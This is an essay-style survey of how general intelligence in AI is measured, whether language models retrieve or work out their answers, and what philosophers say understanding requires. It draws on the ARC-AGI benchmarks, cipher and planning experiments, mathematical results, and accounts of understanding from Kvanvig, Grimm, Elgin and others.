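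Humans can solve all of the games. The best model at the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July 2026, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this newer model scored 30.2% on the games and 97.5% on the original puzzles. In September it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two scores for OpenAI's new model. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

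In Chen and colleagues' terms, these scores are for two different embedded systems, and neither measures the model alone. If OpenAI's features would help with any long task, the higher score may be the better guide to what the model can learn with a decent memory. If they suit this kind of game in particular, some of the skill belongs to the engineers. The foundation compares models using the standard harness, and the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is remarkable in itself.

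### Fast learning or bought skill?

At least some of the skill models show on ARC-AGI-2 probably came from training on similar puzzles. The format never changes, so a developer can generate any number of such puzzles and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from the earlier tests that even a carefully made set of fixed puzzles loses its value as developers gather training data that target it. Models can also reach the right grid with the wrong rule. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared costs and found that some systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

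It is harder to score well on ARC-AGI-3 without learning quickly. A table of stored moves is of little use in a game the system's developers have never seen, and a player who finds the goal by blind trial and error loses points. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that it can learn new games of this kind quickly.

But the score measures only what happens during the game. Chollet's formula also accounts for the knowledge and experience a system already has, and a language model has been trained on trillions of words of text and has had an unknown amount of practice on puzzles and games. In 2019 he wanted to exclude systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, because comparing them with humans would be unfair. On a strict reading, that could rule out every current language model. However, the human players also had prior experience, and many had presumably spent years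 playing video games. To settle the matter, we would need to know how much of the solution to a new game was already in the model's weights, and there is no accepted way to measure that.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. This fits the foundation's descriptions of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* claims to capture only some aspects of general intelligence, and *ARC Prize 2025* presents the benchmark as a way to find out what AI still lacks. A perfect score means that this test can't reveal any more gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a related worry that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure talent for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Small video games are a wider class than coloured grids, but still a narrow part of what people do.

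### Breadth

A different approach is to list the main abilities of the human mind and check how many a machine has. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and the theory explains this with a general ability at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. The paper turns the broad abilities into ten components, each worth ten points out of a hundred.

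| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but none for storing new long-term memories. These scores are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better, at least on reasoning.

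Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement on narrow tests but objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories would get nine points for speed and lose only ten for memory. Reynolds doubts that we could call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also responds to the use of a simple average. The choice of average can change the result greatly, since a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

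That seems too harsh. People with severe amnesia can't form new lasting memories, but they can still reason and hold an intelligent conversation. It would be odd to say they have no general intelligence, even though they have lost an ability that matters a great deal in most jobs.

Chollet objects to lists of this kind more fundamentally, because he regards reading and writing as products of learning and would leave them out of a test of general intelligence. Developers can also prepare a system for any test whose tasks they know in advance. A human who gets full marks in mathematics has shown an ability to learn, because people aren't born knowing algebra and can't read every textbook. The same marks are weaker evidence of that ability in a machine that has read most of those textbooks.

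### What the list leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues also had to decide which human abilities an AI doesn't need. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they dropped six physical or sensory domains from an earlier list of sixteen, which includes smell, touch and the control of movement. Dropping them is natural if AGI is a purely mental achievement.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but makes the opposite choice. It proposes a score for generality in which the senses and movement together make up half:

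G = 0.5 × (average score for reasoning) + 0.5 × (score for senses and movement)

A program that reasoned perfectly about numbers, pictures, language and new problems but had no body would score 0.5, though it might be close to AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. No experiment could show which weighting is correct, because the disagreement is about what to count.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we can't cleanly separate cognitive tasks from physical and social ones. A nurse who notices that a patient is getting worse is making a cognitive judgment, but that judgment depends on seeing the patient's skin and movements and on knowing that this particular person never complains. Without the physical and social parts, the task may be reduced to reading a written case description, and whoever wrote it has already done much of the thinking by deciding what to include.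 We may therefore learn less than we expect about human work from a high score on its "cognitive part", though Mitchell's objection doesn't show that a machine without a body can't be intelligent.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, the UC San Diego academics in Johnson's report, argued in a 2026 *Nature* comment that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Their complaint that machines are held to a higher standard than individual humans is fair. Few adults could match GPT-5's results in mathematics, and a definition of general intelligence that excludes most people is flawed.

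It is less clear that the conclusion follows. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms and argues that we lack adequate methods for assessing it. When a person passes a bar exam, we can assume they have many other abilities that usually go with that one, but we have to test a machine for each of them separately.

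People can also learn to do things they cannot yet do. An accountant who knows nothing about plumbing could learn the trade by working with a plumber for a year. GPT-5's zero for storing memories suggests that it could not have done the same on its own, however much it already knew about plumbing. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a broad range of skills may consider this gap minor and find it plausible that general intelligence has arrived. The gap is more serious if intelligence is the ability to acquire skills. Astra's results show that a model can now learn a small game about as efficiently as a person, at least with OpenAI's own harness, but a game takes far less time than an apprenticeship.

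## Do language models retrieve their answers or work them out?

People often ask language models about law, medicine, software and homework. So much has been written on these subjects that a correct answer could come from the model's training data. Quanta Magazine points out in the introduction to its interview with Mitchell that whether a model reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning affects how far we can trust it and how closely we need to supervise it.

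Retrieval, strictly speaking, means finding a stored item that matches the question, as Block's machine does. Most sceptics mean something looser, better called pattern matching, in which a system answers by similarity to stored or learned examples without using the structure that makes the answer correct. Someone who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 retrieves the answer. Someone who guesses that 13 × 13 also ends in 4 matches a pattern, and someone who multiplies works it out.

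### What the sceptics claim

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this debate its best-known phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They describe a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, guided by probabilities about how the pieces combine, "but without any reference to meaning". They treat language as a pairing of forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings, and argue that a model trained on text gets only the forms. People in conversation also have something they want to get across, and they keep track of what the other person knows and thinks. Bender and her colleagues argue that when a model's text seems coherent, the reader has supplied the coherence, because we interpret any fluent text as if somebody meant something by it.

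There are two claims here. One is that the words mean nothing to the model, which could be true even of a machine that solved every mathematical problem correctly. The other, that the model only recombines pieces of text, is about how it produces its answers, and experiments can test it.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati makes the second claim more precise. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval", because they rebuild a likely continuation word by word, whereas a database returns a stored record unchanged. On his account, models are creative and also make things up because they mix pieces of their training text. Rebuilding text this way also means that a model can't be relied on to reproduce even an answer that appeared many times in its training text.

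Kambhampati accepts that finding patterns is useful in reasoning, but he doesn't count a good hunch as reasoning unless the system can establish that the hunch is correct. He compares models to job candidates asked why manhole covers are round. The first interviewer to ask this may have learned something about how a candidate thinks, but interviewers now mostly learn who has practised on lists of interview questions.

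A third version treats language models as a technology for passing on culture. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare them with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses information about who wants what and how hard it is to make, and buyers can use it without knowing the details. A language model similarly condenses a huge body of text and lets people use it in new ways. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. Cosma Shalizi (2025), a statistician and co-author of the paper, was blunter on his own website, calling language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

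Farrell and colleagues say that models can reorganise and transform what people have written, not merely copy it, and they allow that some future artificial system might investigate the world for itself. But they expect models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones, because developers train them to do well on average. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 restatement by Farrell and Shalizi published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that a model may give no sign that it is dealing with an unfamiliar situation.

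The comparison with markets implies that language models could work out more of their answers than Shalizi's phrase suggests. Before trading begins, nobody may know the price at which wheat will sell, and it isn't written down anywhere. The market produces it from what many people know. If language models resemble markets, they could produce answers that no author wrote.

### Near the examples and far from them

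Statisticians distinguish interpolation, predicting cases similar to the training data, from extrapolation, predicting cases the data hardly cover. Suppose a variation on LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, contains the distances for one, two and three seconds (4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres) and fills gaps by drawing straight lines between entries. For 2.5 seconds it returns 31.9 metres, close to the correct 30.6. For ten seconds it extends its last line and returns 216 metres instead of 490. EQUATION, which calculates the distance from a formula, gets both right.

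Millière and Buckner use this distinction to state a more sophisticated form of scepticism, according to which language models succeed by interpolating between memorised examples and become unreliable further from those examples.

It is hard to say what "further away" means for language, though. The sum of two twenty-digit numbers that nobody has ever added is an ordinary addition problem, even though its string of characters is unlike anything in the training data. If we count it as close to the training data because that data contains other additions, then a system that has learned to add is also "only interpolating", and the sceptic's claim no longer conflicts with the claim that the model works out its answers. To count against that claim, the sceptic's claim has to be about superficial similarity, such as familiar wording or numbers.

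Models learn to predict the next token, but this doesn't show that they only retrieve their answers. Arguing that it does repeats the redescription fallacy. Training a model to predict text can even reward working answers out, because the surest way to predict what comes after "4,817 + 2,396 =" is to do the sum.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* comes close to this fallacy when it argues that a language model's text can't be based on any model of the world or of the reader, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. So does Kambhampati when he says that nothing in how models are trained suggests they could reason in a principled way. Facts about training can be good evidence. Millière and Buckner accept, for example, that mathematicians can prove limits on what a transformer can compute. But without such a proof, we have to test the trained model.

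### Common and rare ciphers

A better use of the training objective is to predict where models will go wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrowed an idea from biology: if we know what problem an animal evolved to solve, we can guess its strengths. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds each year and has a better memory for places than related birds that depend less on hidden food. Language models are trained to predict internet text, so McCoy's group expected them to do better on common tasks and probable answers, even when the right answer didn't depend on probability.

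Their clearest test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". All 25 possible shifts use the same procedure, but three are much more common online than the others. A shift of 1 is the obvious example for an explanation, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on message boards use 13. The researchers encoded 100 ordinary sentences with every shift, told the model which shift they had used and gave it an example.

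GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with every uncommon shift. Its mistakes were often fluent sentences. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", encoded with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

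Other tasks showed the same pattern:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Make a word from a list of words | Use the first letters | 76% | Use the second letters | 3% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Put a sentence into a play language | Pig Latin (add "ay") | 39% | An invented variant (add "uv") | 13% |

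The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web is full of worked examples. The rare one has no particular use.

GPT-4's results fit the sceptic's account well. Someone who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 by counting through the alphabet can also decode a shift of 2. GPT-4's failure to do so suggests that it had learned something specific to the common ciphers, perhaps which coded words match which English words. But it had to answer without the long written reasoning that later models use, and the researchers didn't claim that any of these tasks was beyond language models in principle.

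McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Approximate retrieval is a poor explanation for that result, because second-letter acronyms were presumably still rare on the internet.

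Probability still mattered, however. The model's accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. The probable sentences came from news articles, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The researchers made the improbable ones by replacing some of the words and shuffling the result, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The model also had trouble with rare tasks when the researchers made them harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", for example, it became less accurate at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. Even where accuracy was equal, the model sometimes wrote many more tokens of reasoning for the rare version of a task.

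The bias in o1 looks more like an imperfectly executed procedure than the absence of one, because irrelevant content affects people's reasoning too. A proofreader may overlook a missing word because the sentence makes sense with it. Many people also accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because they already believe the conclusion, although it doesn't follow from the premises. We don't conclude from such mistakes that people can't reason. Millière and Buckner cite experiments by Lampinen and colleagues (2024) in which language models made similar errors on logical problems and were less confident on the problems that took people longer. GPT-4's drop from 76% to 2%, however, is too large to be explained as the imperfect execution of a procedure.

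### Renamed blocks, altered sums and long puzzles

Kambhampati's group looked for the same weakness in planning. They tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a set of problems about moving blocks one at a time into a required arrangement, and it produced a correct plan for about 30% of them. The group then disguised the names of the objects and actions. Replacing "stack" with "feast", for example, changes only the wording of a correct plan. Kambhampati reports that GPT-4's accuracy collapsed on the disguised problems, which ordinary planning software solves without difficulty.

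This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words. It doesn't quite show that it had no ability to plan, since people would also find it harder to plan in terms of feasting on blocks. Kambhampati further argues that if extra training on planning problems improved a model's score, the training would only have turned planning into retrieval. That makes his view too hard to refute, because practice also improves people's planning. Disguising the problems again would show what the training achieved.

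Other researchers changed the problems but kept the method of solution, or changed the rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2024) gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules. One example is arithmetic in base nine, which has no digit 9 and writes nine as "10". 35 + 48 is 83 in ordinary arithmetic but 84 in base nine. Someone who understands carrying can adjust, but a system that has only absorbed ordinary sums will tend to answer 83. The models did noticeably worse under the altered rules but didn't fail completely, which suggests that they use a mixture of general methods and habits tied to the usual rules.

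*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) made smaller changes to school mathematics problems. Models became less accurate when only the numbers changed, and adding an irrelevant clause could reduce accuracy much more. If a baker sells 12 loaves on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and five of them are slightly smaller than usual, the total is still 27. A model that subtracts five has probably reacted to a phrase that often signals subtraction. Schoolchildren make this mistake too, partly because they expect every number in a problem to matter. The loss of accuracy when only the numbers change is harder to excuse, provided the new sums are no more difficult.

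*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules, and found that accuracy collapsed once the puzzles became large enough. Critics replied that some of the tests measured something other than reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, or 32,767 moves for fifteen. At ten tokens per move, a full solution would take over 300,000 tokens, which may be more than a model can write in one answer. Some of the other puzzles had no solution, so no answer could have counted as correct.

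These replies explain only some of the failures. A model that fails on a solvable puzzle whose solution fits within its output limit has still made a mistake. But a model could know a procedure and still slip when carrying it out thousands of times, and few people would write out a thousand moves correctly by hand. Asking the model for a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs might be a fairer test of whether it knows the procedure.

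All of these results concern models from 2025 or earlier. We would learn little just by running the same items on a 2026 model, because developers have had time to train on them. Millière and Buckner wrote in 2026 that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of a trick question, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but the test they cite for this dates from 2023.

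### Do the written steps show reasoning?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which seem to show directly how they reach their conclusions. Writing these steps does help the models solve problems. A transformer does only a fixed amount of computation for each token, and Millière and Buckner explain that it cannot solve some problems with many dependent steps unless it can write down intermediate results and use them.

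But the written steps may be a poor guide to what the model is doing. When a person works through a proof on paper, each line usually depends on the lines before it. In the experiments that Millière and Buckner discuss, the validity of a model's steps sometimes had surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer was correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. So written steps, whether convincing or muddled, don't prove how the model reached its answer.

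Other evidence comes from tracing a model's answers back to its training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical questions, the influential documents rarely contained the answer but tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, and the same documents influenced several questions that called for the same method. For example, a page that explains how to calculate the slope of a line can help a model find the slope between any pair of points.

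This suggests that we should ask whether a model retrieves or reasons for each kind of question rather than for the model as a whole. The same model may recall the height of a mountain and calculate the slope of a line. The finding also fits the cultural-technology view better than one might expect. *AI as Social Technology* mentions that a model's output can in principle be traced back to individual texts and their authors. In the mathematical cases, the answer does come from human authors, but through a method the model learned from their texts, much as a student learns one from a textbook.

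### Problems nobody had solved

For most of these tests, the training data may have contained something very similar. This is less likely for unpublished problems, and even less likely for open problems, which nobody has solved.

FrontierMath is a collection of largely unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in many FrontierMath problems and revised the collection in between, but corrections can't account for a rise of this size. Unless the problems or close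 variants leaked into the training data, Astra must have combined known methods in ways it hadn't seen in any solution.

The problems in FrontierMath have answers that their authors already know. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI went further and published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a proof has been checked, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new and worthwhile.

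A collection of successes also doesn't show how often the model fails. In a fixed-budget run of a 2026 test, AI solved 2 of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or about 3%. This low rate does little to support the view that models retrieve their answers. If the two solutions are correct and were not already in the literature, the system can't have looked them up.

Kambhampati could reply that this is what he recommended all along. He thinks language models are excellent at generating ideas and should work with a separate program that checks those ideas. In two studies, his group found that models did worse when they checked their own answers, because they rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong ones. He also warns that if a person who knows the answer keeps telling a model to try again, the person may be the one solving the problem, as happened with Clever Hans, a horse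 that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A formal checker avoids this danger.

But a checker can only reject bad proofs, so something else has to produce the good ones. If a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and random guessing would almost certainly never find a correct one. If a model finds a proof after a feasible number of attempts, it has done most of the work of choosing the steps before the checker runs. We could still call this "approximate retrieval", but then a mathematician who tries familiar techniques on a new problem until one works is also retrieving.

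Mathematics suits these systems in one respect, because the problem is usually clear and there is a definite standard for a correct solution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less clearly defined work. They gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

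There were only two cases, and authors may be hard to please when someone else takes up their question. Still, the agents had trouble even though they could write and run the necessary code. Open-ended research requires deciding what would count as an answer and whether a result is convincing, and published text contains far less of that judgment than of finished results. The agents' trouble may be an example of the weakness in unfamiliar situations that Farrell and colleagues predict, or it may be a lack of judgment unrelated to retrieval.

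### What survives of the retrieval view

Language models never had enough storage to plausibly look up complete answers for more than a fraction of their output. A more defensible claim is that they succeed only where a question superficially resembles their training data. That described GPT-4's performance on ciphers reasonably well, but it fits o1 badly, and the mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against it as an account of what the best models can do.

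The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that models can work out answers but do so more reliably when the task is common and the answer is the kind of thing people write. The experiments with o1 support this directly. The pattern may not hold to the same degree in newer models, but it gives users good reason to check unusual cases with particular care, especially since a wrong answer may be just as fluent as a right one.

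The cultural-technology view is also still tenable as an account of where models get their abilities. Models learn their methods from human writing, and human ratings shape how they use those methods. This doesn't mean that they only give access to what people have written, just as an engineer who learned everything from books isn't limited to repeating them. Farrell and colleagues' claim that models don't investigate the world and revise their beliefs as people do is better supported, but it is a different criticism from saying that models only retrieve their answers.

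None of this addresses the other half of the parrot argument, that the words mean nothing to the model. A correct proof shows that a system can follow the structure of a mathematical problem, but not that it knows what "water" refers to. Bender and Gebru's group could accept every result in Lean and still make that argument.

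## What does understanding a subject require beyond correct answers?

People can also give correct answers about things they don't understand. Suppose a firefighter tells a child that a house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child can then correctly say why the house burned, and many philosophers would say that the child knows why, because the answer is true and came from a reliable person. But the child has no idea how a wire could start a fire, so the child doesn't *understand* why the house burned down.

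Philosophers who study knowledge use this example, which goes back to Duncan Pritchard, to separate understanding from knowledge. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) adds the case of a scientist who knows that a reaction depends on oxygen but doesn't understand why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), knowledge can be easy to get and can come in isolated pieces. Someone can know that it is raining by glancing out of the window, with no idea what causes rain. Understanding usually takes more work and concerns how things are connected.

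Philosophers disagree about how much the child is missing. Bradford Skow argues that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid and still not understand why, if they can't say how acid changes the colour. By that standard, most of us understand very little. People who chop onions usually think they understand why their eyes are watering, and few could describe the chemistry. But unlike the child, who has only learned a sentence, they have noticed that the watering starts when they chop and stops some time after they finish.

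Language models learn most of what they know from human writing, so they depend even more than the child on being told things. Myles Burnyeat held that telling people something doesn't normally pass on understanding the way it passes on knowledge. A teacher can explain how diabetes works without the students understanding it. A system might still gain understanding from text, since students learn from books too, but they have to put the pieces together for themselves. Sometimes one word is enough, as when a friend explains a late arrival by saying "traffic", but only because the listener already knows how traffic delays people.

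### One fire, five accounts

To compare the main accounts of understanding, we need to know more about the fire. Suppose there was a loose joint in the wire behind a wall socket. A joint gives off heat at a rate of

P = I² × R

where P is the heat in watts, I is the current in amperes and R is the joint's resistance in ohms. A sound joint might have a resistance of 0.005 ohms and the loose one 0.5. When someone plugs in a heater that draws 10 amperes, the sound joint would give off 10² × 0.005 = 0.5 watts. The loose one gives off 10² × 0.5 = 50 watts in a tiny spot, which can char the insulation and eventually set fire to the wood beside it. The circuit breaker cuts the power only above 16 amperes. Since the loose joint doesn't raise the current, the breaker never trips.

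Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping how the pieces of information about it are connected. Stephen Grimm locates the connections in the world, so that understanding means grasping how some things depend on others. We could diagram the fire with arrows from current and resistance to heat, from heat to fire, and from current to the breaker. Grimm calls such a map "mobile" because someone who grasps it can follow how a change at one point would spread to the others. On either view, a machine would need an internal state that connects the heater, the joint and the breaker in the right way, which a stored sentence about faulty wiring doesn't do.

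James Woodward explains the metaphor of "grasping" as the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?" If a lamp that draws 1 ampere had been plugged in instead of the heater, the loose joint would have given off only half a watt, and the house probably wouldn't have burned down. A 6-ampere breaker would have cut the power. Someone who understands the fire also knows that blue walls would have made no difference. Such questions are easy to put to a machine, but they have to be unusual, because people have written a great deal about electrical fires and the machine could repeat an answer from its training text.

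Alison Hills describes a set of abilities she calls cognitive control. If you understand why something happened, you can explain why, and do the same in similar cases. You can also reason from the cause to the effect. Someone who understands the fire could explain why a kettle's plug has melted, and would expect trouble on hearing that a neighbour has a heater on a loose socket. Hills also requires a correct belief about the reason. This makes her account harder to apply to machines because, as Chen and colleagues point out, whether current AI systems have beliefs is controversial.

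Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, ties understanding to the skilled use of a theory. A student can recite P = I² × R and still not know which current to put into it. An electrician can see without calculating that a heater is more dangerous than a lamp, and knows that the formula is relevant here but the colour of the cable isn't. To test a machine for this skill, we could describe a house in everyday language, include plenty of irrelevant detail, and ask where a fire is most likely to start.

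Daniel Wilkenfeld thinks of understanding as a kind of compression. Someone who understands a subject has a compact representation from which they can recover the facts they need, instead of remembering thousands of them separately. For example, the formula for the heat a current produces in a resistance replaces a table of 10,000 entries covering 100 currents and 100 resistances. Compression alone can't be enough, because a program that compresses text files doesn't understand the text. The system also has to be able to use what it has compressed.

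These accounts leave open whether it matters how someone came to grasp the connections. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in a history book into a truth. He thinks this reader could understand the history, although beliefs that are true by such luck aren't knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues against most epistemologists that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can spoil it in the same way. Pritchard and Hills take a position in between. They think you can understand why a house burned down without knowing why, if you happen to ask the one person in town who tells the truth about the fire while everyone else spreads false stories.

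Developers train language models on text that contains both good and bad explanations. On Kvanvig's view, a model that has the right connections understands the subject, however it got them. Grimm's view would also require us to check that the model's training reliably favours true explanations over false ones.

### Can false assumptions give understanding?

Physics students learn about slopes by imagining one without friction. If it is tilted at 30 degrees, a block sliding down it accelerates at g × sin 30° ≈ 4.9 m/s². No such slope exists, but thinking about it seems to help students understand real ones. This is a problem for *factivism*, the view that understanding has to rest on truths. Kvanvig accepts factivism, at least for the central parts of a subject.

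Catherine Elgin rejects factivism, the view that an account must be true to provide understanding. She compares simplified models, called idealisations, to a paint sample, which may differ slightly from the shade it stands for but still shows what the shade is like. The ideal gas law, for example, describes a gas whose molecules exert no forces on each other at a distance. No real gas is like this, but the law still shows us something that real gases have in common. Angela Potochnik also rejects factivism, because the world is so complex that scientists have to pick out a few causal patterns and neglect the rest. Their picture of the whole is therefore never strictly true.

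Factivists can reply with an argument from Michael Strevens. The ideal gas law helps explain why halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, and the forces between the molecules make almost no difference to that. Setting those forces to zero correctly conveys that they don't matter here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Potochnik wants to explain the behaviour of an actual gas in all its detail, while Strevens wants to explain something more general, such as the fact that the gas expanded.

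The slope example supports Strevens's view, up to a point. If the coefficient of friction between the block and the slope is 0.05, the block gains about 4.5 metres per second every second, and ignoring friction causes only a small error. If the coefficient is 0.6, a block at rest stays where it is. A false assumption, such as a frictionless slope, can therefore help people understand, but only if they know roughly when it applies.

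This suggests that we can reasonably ask whether a system can detect when a simplification has stopped working. EQUATION, the program that calculates falling distances without air friction, would fail this test because it returns the same distance for a feather as for a stone. We shouldn't require a system's internal model to be exactly true, because no scientist could meet that requirement.

### Newton's laws and Kepler's

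A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round has understood something. An astrophysics lecturer would expect more from a student, and a panel of experts would expect more still. Wei, who gives this example, points out that a student who walks into a room full of experts faces a higher standard but doesn't lose any understanding. Most philosophers agree that understanding comes in degrees, but they disagree about what makes it deeper.

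One idea, with roots in the work of Philip Kitcher, is that deeper understanding rests on more basic principles. Johannes Kepler found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Isaac Newton's laws imply this. For a circular orbit of radius r, the Sun's pull has to equal the force that keeps the planet on its circle:

G × M × m ÷ r² = m × v² ÷ r

where G is the gravitational constant, M and m are the masses of the Sun and the planet, and v is the planet's speed. The planet covers the distance 2πr in one year, T, so v = 2πr ÷ T. Putting this into the equation and rearranging gives

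T² = (4π² ÷ (G × M)) × r³

This is Kepler's law, plus the fact that the constant depends on the Sun's mass. Nobody can derive Newton's laws from Kepler's in the same way without further assumptions.

Someone who thinks understanding is an ability will also prefer Newton, but because of what his laws allow us to do. If the Sun had four times its mass and the Earth stayed at the same distance, Newton's laws imply that the year would last half as long. Kepler's law, which he found by studying the planets orbiting our Sun, gives no answer. Newton's laws also cover moons, comets and falling apples.

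Different measures of how deeply someone understands a subject can conflict. *Explicating objectual understanding* says that someone understands a subject better the better they can use a theory of it, the better the theory fits the facts and the better their reasons for accepting it. An ancient astronomer who believed that the planets circle the Earth could predict where Mars would appear next month. A modern ten-year-old knows that the planets circle the Sun but can't make that prediction. The astronomer is better at using a theory, but the child's theory fits the facts better, so it isn't obvious who understands the planets better. It could be just as unclear how well a machine understands a subject if it makes excellent predictions from a strange internal model.

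Wei has built a formal logic for claims of this kind, in which Uᵢⁿφ means that person i understands why φ is true by the nth standard. Higher numbers mark stricter standards. Anyone who meets one standard also meets all the lower ones, and ideal understanding means meeting every standard in an endless series. The first standard requires only an explanation, so the child in the fire example meets it. The second, which Wei takes to be everyday understanding, also requires an explanation of why the first explanation works, such as how a loose joint gets hot. The logic doesn't define what makes one standard stricter than another, but it shows that the question "Does the model understand?" is incomplete unless we specify a standard.

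### Does grasping require experience?

David Bourget argues that grasping is a matter of conscious experience. If he is right, a machine without experience would grasp nothing, however well it answered. An example from Chen and colleagues makes this kind of view attractive. Someone who has learned that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth seems to understand the difference in size much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, although they have learned no new figure.

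A common objection is that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter takes off or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. A believer in a conspiracy theory may have the feeling more strongly than a scientist. De Regt concludes that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

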